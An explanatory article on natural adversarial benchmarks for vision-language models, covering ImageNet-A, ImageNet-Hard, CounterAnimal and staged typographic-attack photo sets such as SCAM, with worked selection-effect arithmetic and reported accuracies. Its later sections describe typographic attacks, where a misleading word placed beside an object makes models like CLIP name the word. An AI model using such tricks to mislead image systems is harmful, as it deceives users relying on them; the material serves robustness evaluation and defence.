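# Testing vision-language models under naturally occurring adversarial conditions

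## What counts as a natural adversarial test

Vision-language models (VLMs) are trained on images and text together. People use them to label photographs, find objects in a scene and answer questions about camera images. They do very well on the fixed public test sets used for leaderboards, but they still get some pictures wrong that a child would get right. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a collection of staged photographs, opens with one such picture, which shows a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". Given the choice between "clock" and "taxi", a model assigns a probability of 87.6% to "taxi", although the clock is in plain view.

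Researchers now build whole test sets from failures like this one. Knowing how a model arrives at "taxi" helps explain what such a set can show.

### Two kinds of model

A contrastive encoder is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in a shared space, so one can measure how well an image and a sentence match. The best-known example is CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training used no list of categories, and instead pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of all mismatched pairs apart.

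That leaves the user free to supply the categories afterwards. For every class, write a sentence such as "a photo of a clock" and run it through the text encoder. Run the photograph through the image encoder. Then take the cosine similarity between the image vector $u$ and each text vector $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The class with the highest similarity wins. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no labelled examples for the task. It works surprisingly well: the best CLIP model of 2021 got 76.2% on ImageNet-1K, a standard test set with 1,000 classes, and so matched an older network (ResNet-50) that had learned from the set's 1.28 million labelled training photographs. The recipe has not changed since, and *Generative Models* (2026)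 still gives it in much the same form.

Some invented numbers make the clock failure less mysterious. Suppose a photograph of the clock without the note scores 0.27 for "clock", 0.22 for "lamp" and 0.19 for "taxi". Clock wins. To turn similarities into percentages, CLIP multiplies them by a learned scale $s$ and applies a softmax, so that class $k$ with similarity $c_k$ gets

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s c_k}}{\sum_j e^{s c_j}}.$$

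With $s=100$, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set, clock gets 99.3%. Now add the note, and suppose the three similarities become 0.25, 0.21 and 0.27. Taxi wins with 87.9%, and clock falls to 11.9%. The similarity for "clock" has hardly moved. A gap of 0.02 is enough to produce a lopsided percentage at this scale, so one shouldn't read 87.6% as a measure of how little the image vector has to do with clocks. (The scale has no bearing on which class wins.)

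The wording of the class sentences also affects accuracy. A bare label can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird. Captions on the web are also rarely one word long. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." in place of the label, and another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 such templates. Two teams that word the sentences differently can therefore correctly report different accuracies for the same model on the same photographs.

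A generative VLM joins an image encoder to a language model, which takes the encoder's output and the user's question and writes a text reply. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, describe LLaVA, a widely studied family of these models, as a frozen CLIP image encoder combined with a large language model. "Frozen" means that the encoder keeps the weights it had after CLIP's training. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model cannot recover it from the picture. Westerhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models share their encoders' vulnerability to misleading notes, though less so when the language model is larger.

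Researchers can't simply use cosine similarity to score a model that replies in sentences. Westerhoff and colleagues instead ask the model what the image depicts, offer the options (a) clock and (b) taxi, and require a single letter in reply. Tu and colleagues compare CLIP and LLaVA on the same images, but score CLIP by similarity and LLaVA by question answering. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore always partly means comparing two procedures. The terminology is also confusing, since many papers use "VLM" only for contrastive encoders and call generative models "LVLMs".

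### Three tasks and their scores

A downstream task is the job someone uses the model for. Three matter most here, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) covers all three in its audit of 22 models.

In classification, the model assigns one label to an image. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-ranked label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an image as correct if the right label is among the first five. The CLIP model with 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet has about 95% top-5 accuracy, so for many of its top-1 errors, the right label was ranked second to fifth.

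Segmentation asks which pixels belong to an object. The model gets a photograph and, in the versions that matter here, a phrase, and marks a region. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the model marked and $G$ the set that an annotator marked, the score is intersection-over-union,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}.$$

If an object covers 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image and a model marks 900 pixels, 600 of them on the object, the union is 1,300 pixels and the IoU is 46%. Pixel accuracy, which Jia and colleagues report alongside IoU, is 93% for the same output, because most of the image is background that the model correctly left unmarked. A model that marked nothing would still get 90% pixel accuracy, with an IoU of zero, so only the IoU is very informative for small objects.

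In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question in ordinary language about an image. Its score is answer accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. This score depends on the rule for judging answers correct. The strictest rule, exact match, gives no credit for "couch" when the reference answer is "sofa".

Chance accuracy differs widely across these tests. Random guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, so an accuracy of 55% is far above chance on ImageNet-1K but only slightly above it on yes-or-no questions.

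### The definition

A natural adversarial item is an input that models get wrong even though people answer it reliably, its label is right, and nobody optimised pixel noise to cause the error. The term goes back to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which collected unmodified photographs that people find simple but image classifiers tend to get wrong. *NaturalBench* (2024), a set of questions about ordinary photographs, extends the idea from images to image-question pairs.

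How reliably people answer has to be measured. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on their photographs at about 90%, but that estimate comes from graduate students who had memorised the list of classes to build the set, and they would probably do better than most people. On *NaturalBench*, a separate group of people scored above 90%. Neither figure is 100%, so people also get some items in these sets wrong. A model that scores 90% does about as well as the people tested, and the items it still gets wrong may not be natural adversarial items.

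The condition on labels matters because selecting a model's failures also selects labelling mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a pool of 10,000 photographs are wrong, and that a model classifies 90% of the correctly labelled ones properly. If we keep only the photographs where model and label disagree, we get 980 real errors and nearly all of the 200 mislabelled photographs. A correct answer would then be marked wrong on about 17% of the set. Hendrycks and colleagues reviewed their images by hand for this sort of reason. They also restricted themselves to 200 ImageNet classes among which a confusion would be egregious, since mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is better evidence of a weakness in a model than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier.

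The classic pixel-noise attack starts from an image $x$ that the model gets right and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model wrong, with no entry of $\delta$ larger than some bound $\varepsilon$. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use bounds of up to 2/255, so no colour value moves by more than two of its 255 steps. People typically see no difference. Such an item easily meets the other two conditions, so only the ban on computed noise excludes it.

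The term "adversarial" fits natural images awkwardly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They insist that the attacker is what makes an input adversarial, and that the input itself need not be special. By that standard, a photograph of a dragonfly on a nature website is not adversarial, however many models misclassify it. Hendrycks and colleagues count such photographs as adversarial because of how they were selected, since somebody searched through many unaltered photographs and kept the ones that caused mistakes.

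### Neighbouring kinds of test

Image corruption (blur, sensor noise, heavy JPEG compression, simulated fog) damages every picture by the same rule, regardless of how models perform on it. Some corrupted pictures stay easy for both people and models, and others become unreadable to both. Only the pictures that people can still read and models cannot would meet the definition, but a corruption test normally reports an average over all the corrupted pictures.

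A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given, such as photographs another team collected by a different method. It is a property of a whole dataset, not of a single picture, and a shifted dataset can consist mostly of easy items. Distribution shifts and natural adversarial tests overlap. Taori and colleagues classify the photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues as a distribution shift, in a subclass for datasets filtered against a model.

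Some items are hard for people too. Camouflage fools us, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, and so do disguises and smoke. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, without task training, did poorly at spotting tumours in lymph-node tissue, but they doubt that a zero-shot score on such a task means much, because almost anyone who had never studied pathology would also do poorly. CLIP also did poorly at counting objects and recognising traffic signs, which people can do without special training. A natural adversarial test should pick up weaknesses of this kind.

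### How natural is natural?

Researchers get their test images in several ways, and "natural" describes some better than others. It best describes found photographs, because the scene and the file are as the photographer left them and only the selection is artificial. In a staged scene, the camera and the object are real, but somebody has arranged the scene to make the model fail, as with the note by the clock. A generated image shows a scene that never existed. A degraded copy is an ordinary photograph, usually from a standard test set, that researchers have degraded with software.

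Taori and colleagues call a test natural if it uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if it uses existing images that somebody modified to test robustness. Degraded copies are therefore synthetic, while the staged clock is natural because nobody altered the image file. Generated images fit neither definition, since they are not photographs or modifications of existing images. The distinction matters because, across 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best, so a score on one kind of test is poor evidence about the other.

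Jia and colleagues use "natural" much more broadly in their April 2026 audit. Their "natural adversarial scenarios" include the photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues, typographic attacks (readable, misleading text in a scene or image) and language-induced images. Language-induced images are generated from text descriptions that an algorithm searched for so that a classifier would misclassify the result.

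There is a case for counting typographic attacks and generated images as natural tests. Text is common in everyday scenes, and people read it without mistaking the object next to it. When OpenAI announced the research in Goh's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), it stressed that typographic attacks work on real photographs and require only pen and paper. For generated images, the best argument comes from Zhu, Xu and colleagues, who devised the method, in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024). Their search turned up traits such as fog and stretching animals, and they then used Google to find real photographs with the same traits. An ordinary image classifier got 21 of 50 of these wrong (42%), compared with 7 of 50 photographs found with randomly chosen words (14%). The sample is small, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance, which suggests that the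 search found more than quirks of the image generator.

The first objection to calling these tests natural is intent. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe their prompts as "maliciously constructed", and a person who writes "taxi" on a note beside a clock to fool a model is an attacker in Gilmer and colleagues' sense. Jia and colleagues also made some of their typographic material by laying wrong class names over existing images in electronic fonts, which Taori and colleagues would call synthetic. The generated images still involve optimisation, but of the words instead of the pixels. It produces descriptions like "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", which comply with the ban on computed noise but describe scenes that are rarely photographed.

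The evidence about people is the weakest point, though. Jia and colleagues cite a human accuracy for Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs but give none for the other material. Zhu and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate, from 1 to 10, how much of the intended animal a set of images contained, and the average rating was 8.1. That is encouraging, but rating images with the intended animal in mind is not the same as naming the animal unprompted.

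The word "natural" seems fair for a handwritten note that is physically in the scene, as long as people still name the object correctly. Text overlaid by software is better described as a simulation of that scene. A generated image is best treated as a hypothesis about which real photographs will cause errors, which researchers then have to test on real photographs, as Zhu and colleagues did with 50.

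## Photographs kept because models fail on them

One way to get natural adversarial items is to collect many photographs, run a model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. The photographs stay unaltered, but the test depends on the model used to filter them, so its scores are easy to misread.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the filtering method from language datasets to build ImageNet-A. Filtering in language work usually removes only the easiest items, but they kept only the hardest. Their 200 ImageNet classes leave out rare animals such as the snow leopard, products that have changed since 2012 such as the iPod, common backdrops such as valleys, and classes that overlap, such as bee, honeycomb and bee house. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because filtering would have left some classes with no images, so they downloaded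 photographs for each class from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people upload and identify pictures of wildlife. They used the users' labels and tags as a first guess at the correct class.

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks. The team fine-tuned one on the 200 classes. The other was a standard 1,000-class network, and the team ignored its outputs for the remaining 800 classes. Both networks classified ten crops of every photograph. The team discarded a photograph if any crop got the right label or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were still far too common, so the team limited each one to 15 photographs on the shortlist. They then went through the shortlist by hand and kept clear photographs that showed only one class.

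The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The team picked 80 of them and could have picked hundreds more with more time. The whole set has 7,500 images.

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed some patterns in the mistakes. Networks overextended visual cues, so they mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders) and digital clocks for keyboards. They also relied on backgrounds, associating wood with nails and snow with shovels. They labeled pictures of a swimming alligator variously as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

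Ordinary classifiers usually got at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes. A ResNet-50 that the team trained from scratch and had not used for the filtering got 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Training against computed pixel noise lowered this to 1.68%, and the best data-augmentation method raised it to 7.3%. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data gave 11.41%. Changing the architecture helped more, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), got 28.2%. Scores have since risen. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 71.28% on the same photographs for CLIP ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model, much closer to the human estimate of about 90%.

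None of these numbers measures the error rate that a user would see. The filter kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or 11%, but only those on which two networks failed on all ten crops. The 11% is therefore too low for one network with one try, although some of the 8,925 are presumably mislabelled, which pushes it too high. The 80 photographs in the final set are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, so a network could get only 2% of the set right and still name most of the dragonflies that people photograph. A filtered set proves that certain failures exist and can be used to check whether other models share them. Measuring how often they happen requires counting failures on photographs drawn at random from the intended use.

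### The selection effect

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each miss 2,000 photographs in a pool of 10,000, and 1,400 of those misses are shared. If the filtered set keeps only the photographs that A missed, A scores 0% by construction, while B gets 600 right and scores 30%. Anyone who saw only the filtered set would conclude that B is much better, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores.

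If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the sets of photographs that A and B miss, B's accuracy on A's misses is

$$1-\frac{|M_A\cap M_B|}{|M_A|}.$$

B's score depends on how many of A's mistakes it repeats, not on its accuracy on the pool. A weaker model C, which misses 3,000 photographs in the pool but only 1,000 of those A missed, would score 50% and beat B. If A's and B's mistakes were unrelated, B would miss only 20% of the 2,000 photographs A missed and score 80%, the same as on the pool.

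A ranking on a filtered set should therefore exclude the model used to filter it. Scores for closely related models are also suspect, since a network with the same architecture and training photographs will probably repeat more of the filter model's mistakes. In the example, keeping every photograph that either A or B missed could restore the balance between them. The set would then contain 2,600 photographs, and each model would get 600 of them (23%) right. A model not used in the filtering could still gain or lose, depending on which model's mistakes it shares.

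AlexNet, a network from 2012, has an accuracy of 56.16% on ordinary ImageNet, and ResNet-50 has 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, Taesiri and colleagues measured 1.75% for AlexNet and 0.21% for ResNet-50, so the much weaker network scores higher. Random guessing among the 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time. ResNet-50 does worse than that, which would be very odd if the photographs had not been picked to make models fail.

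### Zoom and ImageNet-Hard

Part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A turned out to be a matter of framing. The standard procedure for ImageNet classifiers shrinks or enlarges a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then passes on only the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet-A photographs further before they took the centre. That alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Their table of standard scores has 0.21% as the starting point, but the difference hardly matters here.)

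In roughly one photograph in seven, ResNet-50 can recognise the object once it fills more of the frame, so many of the objects must be small and near the middle. The ten crops that Hendrycks and colleagues used would not have shown this, because the usual ten crops change the position and mirror the picture but keep the scale.

Taesiri and colleagues also compared nine positions in the frame, each at a range of zoom levels. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 scored about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst of the other eight positions. The difference was about 23 points on ObjectNet, a set of smartphone photographs with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds, and only 1 to 5 points on the other sets, including ImageNet itself. People easily recognise a small dragonfly in the middle of a picture, so the photographs still count as natural adversarial items. But a network can improve its score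 on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting any better at recognising unusual shapes or poses. Centre zooming helped all the ImageNet-trained networks in the study but did not help CLIP.

The full procedure used 36 sizes at each of the nine positions, producing 324 versions of every image. Taesiri and colleagues counted an image as solvable if a network classified any version correctly. By that standard, AlexNet rises from 56.16% to 90.03% on ordinary ImageNet. These figures need careful interpretation because the network gets 324 tries per image. ImageNet-A has 200 classes, so guessing a different class each time would get every image right within 200 tries, yet ResNet-50 reaches only 66.68%. The rise to 14.58% is better evidence about framing because it allows only one answer per photograph.

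They then used the procedure to select images for a new set, ImageNet-Hard. They gathered candidates from ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and four other sets, which contribute more photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and artificially corrupted images. They kept an image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 failed on all 324 versions of it, so bad framing is unlikely to explain the failures, at least for CLIP.

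This left 13,925 images, many of them bad test items. The team threw out 295 as obviously ill-posed, including an all-black picture labeled "great white shark". The first author flagged another 3,133 as doubtful, and two groups of students reviewed these and rejected 2,280. The team also removed 370 images whose labels have near-duplicates, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The team estimates that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images, or about 1,600, still have label problems. A model that answered every image correctly might therefore score only about 85%.

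The remaining images test a mix of things. Taesiri and colleagues sorted the ordinary ImageNet photographs that no ImageNet-trained network could classify correctly at any zoom. Some were too dark or blurred to make out, and some showed several objects when the label covered only one or two. People would also struggle with many of these. Others showed an object in a rare form, or an illusion such as a shadow that resembles a staircase. These are closer to what a natural adversarial test is meant to measure.

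The same study tested several models on three of the sets, and the results show the selection effect. The scores are top-1 accuracies in per cent, without zooming.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 75.75 | 9.64 | 18.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 71.28 | 1.86 |

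The last three models score almost the same on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scores lowest on the set filtered with ResNet-50s, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores lowest on the set filtered with CLIP ViT-L/14. Filtering evidently also lowers the scores of models closely related to the one used as the filter. A version of this CLIP model that takes larger images gets only 2.02% on ImageNet-Hard, while a model with the same architecture from OpenCLIP, an independent reimplementation trained on different data, gets 15.60%.

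Selection alone may not explain CLIP's 71.28%. CLIP learned from web images, and ImageNet-A came from the web, so CLIP may well have been the better model on the unfiltered pool too. But the filtered photographs can't show how large any such advantage was.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, make the related complaint that CLIP had gained a reputation for robustness on test sets that researchers had designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. They wanted a set that targets CLIP's own weaknesses, particularly its use of spurious features, such as snow, that often accompany a class without being part of it.

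Their set, CounterAnimal, uses photographs from iNaturalist. For each animal they collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs, removed wrong or unclear ones by hand, and labelled the backgrounds as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. They also removed photographs in which the animal didn't take up most of the space, so tiny objects should be less of a problem than in ImageNet-A. They ran a CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M collection, and kept the classes whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Each class's "easy" group contains the photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy, and its "hard" group contains those with the background that gave the lowest. On their project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they call these groups "common" and "counter". CounterAnimal covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and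 5,926 hard photographs.

The filter model correctly identified 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Its accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. Other models show the same pattern, but with smaller drops. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the easy background minus accuracy on the hard one, in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Accuracy drop |
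|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the filter) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

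Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP to these particular backgrounds. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, accuracy drops by 16.52 points for OpenAI's CLIP and 9.99 for the ImageNet-trained model. The selection effect applies here too, but more weakly, because the filter chose backgrounds rather than individual photographs. Chance partly determined which backgrounds it chose. With 150 photographs per background and a true accuracy of 60% on both, the two measured accuracies would differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time. But chance can't produce drops this large across so many other models. The ViT-B/32 drop is 6.7 points smaller with OpenAI's data than with LAION-400M, and 6.0 points smaller with the larger LAION-2B collection, so perhaps 6 points of the filter's own drop occur because it was used to choose the backgrounds.

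That still doesn't make the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models a fair one. The test set contains backgrounds that trouble a CLIP model, and nobody looked for those that trouble an ImageNet-trained one. Wang and colleagues say openly that they wanted the set biased towards CLIP's weaknesses. The contrast also depends on which CLIP one picks. The version trained on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection, and ConvNeXt-L have almost the same accuracy on the easy photographs, and their drops differ by less than 2 points. (Comparisons at matched accuracy go under the name of effective robustness.)

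A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a model is robust, since a model that guessed at random would show no drop at all. LLaVA-1.5, a generative VLM, lost only 9.97 points when it had to choose among 20 labels, but it started at only 40.06% and fell to 30.09%.

Wang and colleagues also explain how CLIP's training could produce the problem. Contrastive training strengthens anything in an image that helps to find the matching caption, and if polar bears nearly always stand on snow, snow helps. Their simplified model has two classes and linear encoders. Each image contains an animal signal of average strength 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and a background signal of strength $\mu$ that matches the class in a share $p$ of the training images. For a test image with the wrong background, the average margin in favour of the right class is proportional to

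$$\sigma^2+2-2\mu p.$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $p=0.95$, this is 1.1 if the background signal is as strong as the animal signal. If the background signal is twice as strong, it is −0.8, and the model gets most of these images wrong. So CLIP's training can make a model rely on backgrounds, at least in a toy model, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the measured drop comes from that reliance.

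### How much of the drop comes from the background?

When the background changes in CounterAnimal, the animal's pose often changes with it, and perhaps the distance and the light. A vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, for example, while one in a tree usually has them folded. Two papers from 2025 object that Wang and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the background without ruling out such differences.

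Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background by cutting out each animal with a segmentation model and painting everything else grey. They then cropped the image to the animal and enlarged the result. If the background caused the whole drop, the drop should disappear once the background is removed. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They infer that the hard photographs are perhaps 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons.

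This is good evidence, though the split isn't exact. The crop also enlarges the animal, so some of the improvement may come from size. On the other hand, poorer cut-outs from a different model left a drop of 12.7 points, which suggests that even the better ones may have included some background. Rubinstein and colleagues picked the cut-out for which CLIP gave the right label the highest probability. Using the label could have inflated accuracy, but a method that didn't use it left nearly the same drop, 8.8 points. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that receives the animal's outline as an extra channel, and report that the drop only fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, since AlphaCLIP still gets the background pixels.

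In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which part of the image led to each error. They grouped the patches of an image into clusters, hid one cluster at a time from CLIP's attention and measured how much the similarity to the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential regions lay mostly on the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background-driven share was almost the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

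If these are shares of the errors, as the paper's other figures imply, background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The difference of 1.4 points is about a tenth of the 14.5-point drop. In Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment, removing the background eliminated over 40% of the drop, but they used a larger CLIP model.

The lower figure is probably too low. Agarwal and colleagues attribute each error to one part of the image, but CLIP's similarity scores for related classes can be so close that a small contribution from the background decides between them. If CLIP attends to a jaguar's coat but the grass behind it changes the result to "cheetah", the method attributes the error to the animal. The researchers' follow-up also points to a larger role for backgrounds. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on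 20 backgrounds each, and CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.78 points on average. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing may have caused some of the errors.

CounterAnimal is still used to test for background bias. For example, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate methods for removing unwanted features from image representations. The evidence supports a real background effect in CLIP, but that effect probably explains much less than the full accuracy drop. A cleaner measurement would need photographs of the same animal in the same pose on both backgrounds, which user-uploaded collections rarely contain.

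## Staged photographs with misleading text

A photographer who stages a scene can change one thing and keep the rest the same, a control that CounterAnimal lacks. In staged test sets for VLMs, the change is usually a written word, as with the note beside the clock.

### Why a written word counts as evidence

Goh and colleagues came across the problem in 2021 while studying what individual units (artificial neurons) in CLIP's image encoder respond to. Many units responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared. One responded to pictures of spiders, Spider-Man in costume and the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. The team then put wrong labels on common objects, which often changed CLIP's answer.

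CLIP learned to read without anyone intending it, because writing in an image often helps to match the image with its caption. Captions for shop fronts, book covers and bottles tend to repeat some of the words on them, so a unit that responds alike to taxis and the word "taxi" is useful on web images. In its last step, however, the encoder reduces the picture to one vector and discards the layout. If a photograph shows a clock and a misleading note, both contribute to that vector, and cosine similarity does not distinguish the object from the label. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, describe this as an entanglement of seeing and reading. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found hundreds of components with unexpected effects on CLIP's predictions, some of them linked to lettering. They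 found such problems in larger CLIP models too.

To measure how often misleading text fools CLIP, Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then labelled them with a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's image features. With "trash", which changed under 8% of the pixels, the classifier labelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. "Shark" produced the label "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. The team had searched for words that worked, so these rates are a poor guide to the effect of a typical word. The classifier uses no class sentences, so the fault must lie in the image features themselves.

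Misleading text can affect people too. In the classic Stroop effect, people naming the ink colour of a word are slower and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and got a very high error rate. Unlike a person, CLIP can't spend longer on a confusing picture.

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) trained one artificial word to go in front of every class name and left both encoders unchanged. Average accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels rose from 46.82% to 64.52%, while accuracy on ten ordinary test sets fell by 0.64 points. Since the image vectors did not change, they must already have held enough information about the objects to classify many of the photographs CLIP had misclassified.

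### Four sets of photographs

Ilharco and colleagues took the photographs in PAINT, the smallest of the four main sets, for *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022). PAINT is also the name of their method, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau collected another set for *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022). Azuma and Matsui created RTA-100, and Westerhoff and colleagues created SCAM.

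| Set | Photographs | Objects | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

(Azuma and Matsui count 171 photographs and 19 objects in the second set. Since 180 is 20 times 9 and 171 is 19 times 9, the two counts probably differ by one object, photographed with each of the eight words and once without.)

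An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points with 110 photographs and about 3 points with 1,000 or more. These margins assume that the photographs are independent, but photographs of 20 objects paired with the same eight words are far from independent. SCAM is only 16% larger than RTA-100 but covers over six times as many objects, and 437 of its object labels appear just once, so a model's errors on a single object can't change its overall accuracy much.

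More importantly, every SCAM photograph has two matched copies. Nine people with nine smartphones photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. For the clean copy, called NoSCAM, the team painted over the word in the note's own colour. For the digital copy, SynthSCAM, they put the same word back in a standard font and the original ink colour. If a model gets the clean copy right and the original wrong, it must be reacting to the word, because the object, light, angle and sticky note are the same in both. RTA-100 has no matched copies, so an error on one of its photographs could also come from an odd-looking object or a bad angle.

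Westerhoff and colleagues give every model two options, the object and the written word. For contrastive encoders, they average the text vectors of 32 sentence templates for each option and compare cosine similarities as usual. They ask generative VLMs the same multiple-choice question as in the clock and taxi example, changing the nouns each time.

Most models score above 97% on the clean copies, because the wrong option names something unrelated to the picture. Nearly all of a model's errors on the photographs with handwritten notes therefore count towards its accuracy drop. A score below 50% on these photographs means the model chooses the word on the note more often than the name of the object.

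### What the notes do to accuracy

Handwritten notes lower the accuracy of the 99 contrastive encoders that Westerhoff and colleagues tested by an average of 26 points, and digital notes lower it by 36. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of these encoders and some of the study's generative VLMs.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22 | 33.85 | 26.44 |
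| ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 96.47 | 60.81 | 33.59 |
| ViT-B-16 (LAION-2B) | 98.71 | 69.16 | 52.28 |
| ViT-B-16-SigLIP | 99.22 | 81.40 | 75.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 61.45 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 55.42 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 85.11 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 64.80 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 83.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 90.28 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 94.58 |

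OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 does the worst of these, picking the written word in about two thirds of the photographs. It scores similarly badly on PAINT (33.64%) and RTA-100 (39.90%). GPT-4o's drop of under 3 points amounts to 31 of the 1,162 photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop amounts to 95.

The 26-point average somewhat understates the drop for encoders that people would actually use, because it includes 13 encoders, out of 99, that were trained on small collections. Their accuracy hardly changes when the word appears, presumably because they never learned to read text, and some of them get only about 75% right even with a blank note. Among the encoders that score above 90% with a blank note, accuracy falls by an average of about 30 points for handwritten words and 41 for digital words.

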